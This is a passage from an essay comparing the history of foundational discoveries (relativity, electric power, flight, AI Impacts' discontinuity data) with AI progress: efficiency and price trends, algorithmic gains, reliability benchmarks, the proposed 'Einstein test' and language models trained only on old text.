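Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, estimates that Einstein's difficulties delayed his discovery of general relativity by about three years. Those years were not all wasted. Janssen and Renn argue that Einstein used his 1913 theory as a scaffold. Once he changed its definition of the gravitational field, most of the surrounding mathematics, including the link to conservation of energy, carried over to the final theory. Later in life, he insisted that only a purely formal principle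 could have led him to the equations, but his notes and letters show a much messier process. This is a good reason to be careful with discoverers' memories of how they made their breakthroughs.

General relativity then had almost no practical use for some sixty years. Its best-known application is satellite navigation, and the first GPS satellite went up in 1978. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground, and engineers have to correct for this because light travels about 11 km in that time. GPS also needed rockets, atomic clocks and computers. When Peter Robinson asked Thiel about the progress from general relativity to the Moon landing, he put a theory and a machine in one series, although Newton's laws are accurate enough to get a spacecraft to the Moon. It makes more sense to compare relativity with other discoveries than with a phone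 or a chatbot.

### From Faraday's ring to the power grid

Electric power also began with a discovery. In 1831 Michael Faraday wound two coils of wire around an iron ring and connected one of them to a battery. A current appeared briefly in the other coil whenever he made or broke the connection, because a changing magnetic field produces a voltage. In modern notation, a coil with $N$ turns gives

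$$\mathcal{E} = -N\,\frac{d\Phi}{dt},$$

where $\Phi$ is the magnetic flux, or roughly how much magnetic field passes through the coil. Anyone could therefore generate electricity by moving a magnet past a coil, and could get more of it with a stronger magnet, more turns or faster motion. Even this had a background, since André-Marie Ampère had worked out the forces between electric currents in the 1820s.

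Faraday's advance was foundational, but nobody could yet light a house with it. Hippolyte Pixii built a hand-cranked generator in 1832. For decades afterwards, most generators used permanent magnets, which were heavy and weak. Around 1866, Werner Siemens, Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Varley separately thought of feeding some of a generator's own current into electromagnets. Zénobe Gramme's generator of 1871 produced a steadier current and was a commercial success.

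Lamps improved over the same period. Early in the century, Humphry Davy showed that a current between two carbon rods gives a dazzling light. By the 1870s such arc lamps lit streets and lighthouses, but they were too bright for a living room. Inventors had been making thin wires glow inside glass since about 1840, but the wires soon burned out. A better vacuum pump, invented in 1865, helped Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States make filaments that lasted. Edison also designed the lamp, the generator and the wiring as one system. He gave his filaments a high resistance so they would draw less current and he could use thinner, cheaper copper wire.

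Edison's power station of 1882 could serve customers only within about a mile. It supplied direct current, which flows one way, at around 110 volts. A wire of resistance $R$ turns some of the power into heat, and the loss depends on the current. To send power $P$ at voltage $V$ takes a current of $P/V$, so

$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2R = \frac{P^2R}{V^2}.$$

Suppose a station sends 100 kilowatts at 100 volts through a wire of 0.01 ohms. The current is 1,000 amperes and the loss is 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the power. At 1,000 volts the same wire loses only 0.1 kilowatts.

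High voltage is dangerous in a home, so engineers needed to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it at the other end. A transformer does this with two coils on one iron core, an arrangement Faraday had built in 1831. It works only while the current keeps changing, so alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, had a great advantage. Engineers at the Ganz company in Budapest made an efficient transformer in 1885, and William Stanley lit shops in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, with alternating current in 1886. Nikola Tesla and Galileo Ferraris each invented a motor that ran on alternating current. In 1891 a line carried power 175 km from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, and by 1896 Niagara Falls was supplying power to Buffalo.

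It took sixty years to get from Faraday's induction ring to the Frankfurt transmission line. Several of the main steps had two or three independent inventors, which suggests that earlier work had brought them within reach of any capable engineer. Electric motors took decades more to transform factories.

### Flight before and after 1903

Powered flight began on 17 December 1903. Orville Wright's first flight that day lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. The longest, by his brother Wilbur, covered 852 feet.

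People had been working on the problem for more than a century. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in Germany and published tables of the lift from curved wings, before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights began with his tables and the standard formula for lift,

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L,$$

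where $S$ is the area of the wing, $V$ is its speed through the air, and $C_L$ depends on its shape and angle. Engineers had long set the constant $k$ at 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights' glider of 1901 lifted far less than they had calculated, and their measurements gave a value of about 0.0033. An aircraft designed with the old figure would get a third less lift than expected, and would have to fly about 23% faster to stay up, because $\sqrt{0.005/0.0033} \approx 1.23$.

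In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. In 1902 they made hundreds of glides to learn how to steer. Car makers had been improving petrol engines since the 1880s, and the Wrights' mechanic, Charles Taylor, built them a light 12-horsepower one. Their rival Samuel Langley had a much better 52-horsepower engine, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Flight needed a light engine, but the Wrights' biggest lead was in control. They had practised banking by twisting the wings and turning with a movable rudder.

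The Wright brothers' machine was almost useless at first, but aircraft improved quickly. Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 1905, and Henry Farman flew 145 miles in 1909. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, tracked the official speed record in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. It found that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, broke it by a margin equal to 19 years of earlier progress. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year.

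The Boeing 747 and Concorde both first flew in 1969. Speeds then levelled off. The American SR-71 set the speed record for a crewed jet, 2,193 mph, in 1976 and still holds it. AI Impacts notes that the fastest Atlantic crossing by a subsonic airliner was made in 1979 by an aircraft built in 1965. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns much more fuel, and most passengers prefer a cheaper ticket. Engineers instead made aircraft safer, quieter and more fuel-efficient, and the cost of a seat fell a great deal.

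### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts also tried to measure how sudden progress has been across many technologies. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. If a measure had been rising by $r$ a year, and then went from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in $\Delta t$ years, the size of the jump in years is

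$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - \Delta t.$$

Superconductors are a simple case. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. By 1986 researchers had one that worked at up to 35 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 kelvins a year. A new ceramic worked at 93 kelvins in 1987, so

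$$D = \frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts counted any jump of more than ten years' progress as a discontinuity, and called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century's progress. The table gives their sizes where the project's main page (AI Impacts, 2015) lists them.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
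|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
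| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Only the 1919 flight clearly belongs to the history of relativity, electrification or flight. The telegraph uses the same science as electric power, but it ran on batteries and came decades before the grid. The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 made the atomic bomb possible, though popular accounts often trace the bomb to Einstein's $E = mc^2$. Relativity itself has no speed or size to plot.

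Even the 1919 jump in transatlantic speed came out of gradual progress. The steamship *Great Western* crossed the Atlantic in 15.5 days in 1838, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*, and liners then got faster little by little. Grace points out that the Wrights' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing takes a range of at least 1,600 miles, and no aircraft had that until 1919, when aircraft were about four times as fast as liners. The Atlantic speed record jumped when John Alcock and Arthur Brown landed in Ireland after 16 hours, because it had not reflected any of the previous sixteen years of improvement in aircraft.

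### Choosing trends after the fact

AI Impacts mostly studied cases that people had suggested because they looked like jumps, so it treats its results as only "a loose upper bound" on how common jumps are. It found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it examined. Even in this sample, these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained a substantial jump.

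The size of a jump also depends on which trend curve and which measure are used. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates more sharply and fits the earlier data on warships well. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power by weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. A jump need not matter much in practice, since the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon. Penicillin was an important advance, yet it produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis.

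*A prior for technological discontinuities* reduces the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 (24%) had a big discontinuity. The Wrights' progress was one of the 12. These judgments are looser than those of AI Impacts, which had also studied eight of the technologies. The author had rated seven of those eight as plausible big discontinuities, but a researcher from AI Impacts replied that its data had confirmed only three.

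A reader of the same post objected that with enough hindsight and enough time in the archives, anyone can make any development look continuous. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether a change surprised other people, as large ships might have surprised the Aztecs. The objection also applies to the histories of relativity, electricity and flight. A historian who starts from a success and works backwards will always find forerunners, and will tend to leave out the many similar efforts that failed. For example, Lorentz's local time looks like a step towards relativity because we know what came next, but Lorentz thought he was repairing the theory of the ether.

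### Different inventions, or stages of the same one?

A single step can be foundational, like Faraday's discovery of induction, or incremental, like adding a few turns to a generator's coil, but a whole technology nearly always involves both kinds. Crawford gives an older example in his newsletter, Roots of Progress (2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but it burned so much coal that it was worth running only where fuel was cheap, mainly to pump water out of mines. James Watt and others made engines more efficient and gave them smooth rotary motion, and it took about a century of such improvements before steam could drive ships and trains.

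Improvements can also add up to something foundational. Car makers made petrol engines lighter for use in cars, and the Wrights could not have flown without a light engine. After 1903 aircraft gradually gained range until they could cross an ocean, which began a new kind of travel, so it is hard to say which flight was the foundational one.

Some methods never reach the goal, however long people improve them, so the difference is not only one of stages. Crawford notes that steam engines were still too heavy for most farm work after two centuries of development, and that tractors became common only with the internal-combustion engine. Astronomers could have kept adding unseen planets to Newton's theory without ever arriving at curved spacetime. Grace's data may show the same pattern. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided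 with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick observation, but it is what one would expect if many jumps mark a switch to a new method with more room to improve. It can be very hard to tell whether people will need to switch while the old method is still improving.

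## Is progress in computing and AI only incremental?

A better argument for calling computing incremental than the triviality of phone games is that all modern computers are the same kind of machine. The English mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and showed that it could carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. Given enough time and memory, a computer from 1950 could run any program written today, so everything since then has been a gain in speed, cost or convenience. The same argument applies to AI. Most large language models use one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, and each new model does a little better on tests than the last.

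A computer that can run any program given enough time may still be too slow to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation used to train a notable language model of 2023 at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At 1,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of machines around 1950, that would take some 400 billion years, or thirty times the age of the universe. Turing's idea of a universal machine is still the basis of computing, just as Faraday's discovery of induction is still the basis of power stations, but few people would call the electricity grid a minor refinement of the iron ring Faraday used.

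Steady improvement is also one of the three conditions for a general-purpose technology, so it can hardly count against one. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI already appears to meet all three. How much the improvements add up to, and whether they included any large new ideas, matters more than whether they were steady.

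### Fred Brooks and the silver bullet

Software engineers have a more practical reason to expect small steps. Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, one of the largest software projects of the 1960s. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divided the difficulty of writing software into essential and accidental parts, using "accidental" to mean incidental. The essential part is working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together, and the accidental part is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within the limits of a real machine. In a payroll program, deciding how to tax someone who changes jobs mid-month is essential, while writing that decision in code is accidental.

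Brooks thought programmers had made most of their big gains by removing accidental difficulties, such as awkward languages and shortages of machine time. Such gains, like those in Gordon's example of indoor plumbing, can happen only once. Brooks predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He included AI among the developments he considered.

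His reasoning comes down to a short calculation. Suppose accidental work takes a share $a$ of programmers' time, and a new tool makes that work $k$ times as fast. Their productivity then rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}.$$

If accidental work takes up half of the total effort, even a tool that eliminated it would only double productivity. A tenfold gain requires accidental work to take up at least nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks doubted that its share was still so high.

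### The 11-day port of Bun

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, is a good test of this argument. Sumner began Bun in 2021 by translating part of an existing program, line by line, into the language Zig, and Bun grew to 535,496 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The port took 11 days, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of it.

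The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why programmers usually dread such projects. A team might guess that a rewrite will take nine months. By then their colleagues have added features to the old version, which the team must copy too, and the job can take more than two years. Sumner thought rewriting Bun without AI would have taken a small team a full year. By that estimate, AI made the work about 33 times as fast in calendar time.

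The ratio is uncertain, because the year is Sumner's own guess and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The new version was barely an improvement as a product. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which was what he wanted.

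So far this fits Brooks's argument well. Translating a finished program is almost entirely accidental work, because the old program already specifies what the new one must do. If such work took 30% of programmers' time, and all of it became 33 times as fast, they would be only about 1.4 times as productive.

But the formula assumes that people keep attempting the same projects. Sumner had ruled out rewriting Bun because users would have got nothing new for a year, and had planned to address its stability problems with stricter coding rules. AI cut the job to under two weeks, so he went ahead and changed Bun's programming language, a choice that had previously been almost permanent.

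The formula also assumes that a tool helps only with accidental work. That was reasonable in 1986, but models that can prove open problems in mathematics are doing some conceptual work. They are less dependable at ordinary jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met its standard for employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

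### More computation, better algorithms and better data

Developers improve AI models by using more computation, better algorithms or better data. Researchers put all three on one scale by asking how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement. If a new method reaches a given level of ability with a third of the computation, it counts as a threefold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute" as

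$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C,$$

where $C$ is the computation a developer uses and $g$ is the combined gain from algorithms and data. Computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If $g$ triples each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold.

Measuring $g$ is much harder than measuring $C$. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less training computation, and measure the trend. Developers often keep training budgets secret, and tests go out of use once models master them, so researchers have few data points. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. The author's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

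An efficiency gain of tenfold a year seems too fast for what has changed inside the models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are broadly similar. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data explains most of the gain. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Alibaba trained its later model, Qwen3, on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to help it on tests. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about them than Qwen3 does.

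Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better training data and better model designs separately. They trained small models using combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would suggest.

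The largest of these experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of what a notable model used in 2023. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data. They also think better designs helped mainly by preventing training from breaking down at large scale, a benefit that experiments with small models can't detect.

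### Falling prices

What users pay is easier to observe. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that AI providers charged per token (a word or part of a word) between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Then they fitted the equation

$$\ln P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2\,t + \varepsilon,$$

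where $P$ is the price of running the whole benchmark, $s$ is the model's score as a fraction, $t$ is the date in years and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. On a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold.

Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To isolate algorithms, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. On GPQA Diamond the price of using these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips became about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing one by the other gives

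$$\frac{4.6}{1.43} \approx 3.2.$$

The mathematics test gives nearly the same answer, 3.3. Carollo and colleagues likewise cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency from algorithms.

The true rate could be quite different, since the 90% interval for the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all open-weight models, they found no clear gain on the science test. They suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed. But separate evidence makes threefold look reasonable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research which found that the computation needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

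Epoch AI's figure is higher because it covers the whole fall in price, whatever the cause. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, at different dates over three years. The price fell about 47% a quarter, which leaves about a thirteenth of the original price after a year (0.53⁴). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

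Like Nordhaus's measurements of light, these measures track the cost of a fixed result, so they allow a fairly direct comparison with older technologies. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did over the century to 1973, which means the price of AI falls as far in under two years as the price of electricity did in that century.

That comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because it compares the first few years of one technology with a century of another. The price of a given level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, also objected that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a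 benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Efficiency gains could come from hundreds of refinements or from a handful of big ideas. The best experimental evidence on this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The small gains also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from the transformer itself, they implied a 21.7-fold advantage over the previous design, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold.

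The previous design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text in order and carries forward a compressed summary of what it has read. A transformer can instead compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating the trend to a 2023 budget gives a 352-fold advantage, even for an early transformer.

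Another gain came from a finding by DeepMind researchers in 2022. Developers who followed the standard advice were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this was worth 3.7-fold at the same budget, if developers had indeed been following that advice. All the smaller improvements together added 2.6-fold, so the total is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400.$$

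Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. The transformer's share is $\ln 352 / \ln 3{,}400$, or about 72%, and it rises to 88% with the 2022 correction.

If these figures are right, most algorithmic progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 was not incremental. Developers switched to the transformer, a method with much more room to improve, as farmers did when they adopted petrol tractors after steam had failed. The transformer also had forerunners, since researchers had added attention, its central mechanism, to older networks in 2014.

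The main weakness of the 352-fold figure is that it extrapolates across about five powers of ten, since the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better. An earlier estimate based on hundreds of published models put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues can't account for. Some of it may come from better data, which they didn't test, or from many small improvements.

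Large and small advances also depended on each other. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The transformer became so valuable because chip makers kept making computation cheaper, much as car makers' lighter engines made the Wrights' flight possible.

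The experiments cover methods only up to 2023. Since September 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Reasoning may be another large idea, but it makes answers longer and more expensive.

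### Ten years of threefold gains

A threefold yearly gain that lasted ten years would multiply efficiency by

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049.$$

If computing improved threefold a year for ten years, the total improvement would be 59,049-fold, and a job that costs $1,000 today would cost less than two cents. But small errors in the yearly rate also compound. The 90% interval for that rate runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, which gives a range of 75-fold to about 200-million-fold after ten years, so the 59,049-fold figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast.

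Even if it were exact, models wouldn't be 59,049 times as useful. Suppose a developer spent the whole gain on training a better model. In the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the part of the prediction error that training can remove shrank in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$. If that held at larger scales, a 59,049-fold gain would multiply the error by

$$59{,}049^{-0.093} \approx 0.36.$$

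Ten years of tripling would therefore remove a little under two thirds of the error. That figure doesn't measure what the model could then do, since a small reduction in prediction error can be enough to turn code that nearly works into code that runs.

The gain from lower prices is also limited. A firm that spends $1,000 a year on AI to sort its post can't save more than $1,000 a year on that job, however cheap AI becomes. If AI makes up 5% of the cost of handling an insurance claim, making AI free cuts that cost by 5%. This is Brooks's calculation again, with AI's share of the cost in place of $a$. The benefit can be larger only if people use AI to do things they would not otherwise have paid for, such as rewriting Bun.

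### Crossing a threshold

A small improvement can matter a great deal when it takes a technology past a threshold. Even if each release improved AI-generated pictures only slightly, people can no longer rely on their eyes to tell which pictures are real. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

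Reliability has thresholds too. Someone who checks every answer can work with a model that is usually right, but someone who wants to stop checking needs one that is almost always right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the reliability of 18 models with 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model was asked every question six times and could not search the web or run code.

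They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which means getting 16 answers right out of 16. If a model answers one question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% by the usual measure but 5/15, or 33%, by this one. The score for the family is the product of the results for its four variants. The table compares successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at the highest reasoning setting the researchers tried.

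| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The newer OpenAI model is only one percentage point better than the older one on a single try, but its failure rate on the stricter measure is less than half as high, at 7.6% compared with 16.6%. A user who checks everything would hardly notice the difference, but it could determine whether a firm is willing to automate a task.

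The same results show the risk of judging models by their best work. The five leading models averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure, so they were inconsistent on about one family of questions in seven, even though many of these questions take a person about a minute.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people try the original question in each family and kept only families where at least three of them solved it. Even so, only 90.8% of the individual answers were right, which is lower than the leading models' single-try scores. They didn't give anyone repeated tries or variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. They also chose questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy tasks.

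Models and people tend to fail on different kinds of questions. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, whereas people did best on the visual questions. Longer reasoning did little to fix these errors. Raising the effort setting on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high added 42 points to its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only 3 points on visual ones. Newer models did much better on visual questions. Consistency rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

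## Has AI made a discovery comparable with relativity?

By December 2026, AI had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but it had not produced a new theory of nature comparable with relativity. Everyday reliability is a poor guide to whether AI can make a great discovery, because a model that makes basic mistakes about pictures may still be able to prove a famous theorem.

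Researchers have tried to find out whether AI could make a discovery comparable with relativity. Ordinary models are trained on text about relativity, so researchers have to either leave the theory out of the training data or invent a problem whose answer has never been published.

### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he offered this "Einstein test" as a sign of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. By October he expected such a system within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within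 Three Years*. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version of the test, in which the AI's knowledge stops at 1901 and it must produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in a 1907 review article, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. An AI trained on everything up to 1911 could read the idea that general relativity started from, but it would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations. A 1901 cutoff excludes Einstein's work on relativity and the finished form of the Lorentz transformations.

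Other researchers have turned the idea into a protocol. The developers first tell a testing team how their system works and how they train it. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it and nothing later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time faced. If the system requests an experiment, experts supply the data, provided that people of the period could have obtained it. The test ends when the system reports success, submits a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it has to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

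Einstein published the wrong equations in 1913 and defended them, so he would have failed under these rules. A fair test would have to let the system keep working after a mistake.

It is also hard to describe the problem without giving away part of the answer. One suggestion for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. The theory predicted it, and experimenters first measured it in 1938. Mentioning it reveals that time depends on motion, which was Einstein's main step. Testers could give away less by providing a long list of the puzzles physicists were discussing in 1905, including all those that led nowhere.

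### Models trained on old text

To keep later knowledge out, developers have built vintage language models, which they train only on text written before a chosen year. Michael Hla built one, GPT-1900, to attempt the test itself. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so a stricter version starts from a model trained without it. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes how Hla trained the stricter version on physics texts from before 1900, going through them five times, to prepare it for learning to make discoveries by trial and error. It can take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at a time, far less than the length of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity.

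Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size, on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers. The text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before special relativity. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) mention Hla's project as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, but they know of no AI that has found a new framework for physics.

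*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger vintage model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because relativity was already famous by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest asking vintage models for later ideas, such as Turing's universal machine of 1936, but their first experiment tested simple programming. They showed the models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 tries at writing each new one. The models succeeded only when the answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

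TypewriterLM has a better cutoff date for testing whether a model could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested its general abilities and knowledge of history but didn't ask it to make discoveries. It would be badly prepared to rediscover relativity because its training text contains little of the relevant physics. Over 99% of the text comes from books and only 0.13% from Royal Society papers, and all of it is in English, while Einstein and many of the people he relied on published in German, French or Italian.

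Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
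| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 scored no better than chance on the harder questions, and a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters beat all three vintage models.

Part of the gap comes from the questions, which assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. It did better, but its lead roughly halved once they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Bad scans also hurt performance. In their experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-read copies of old texts as from human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Even on questions about the past, vintage models do badly. On the knowledge section of *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, two versions of Talkie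 scored 20 and 23, while two leading modern models scored 94 and 98.

### Leaks from the future

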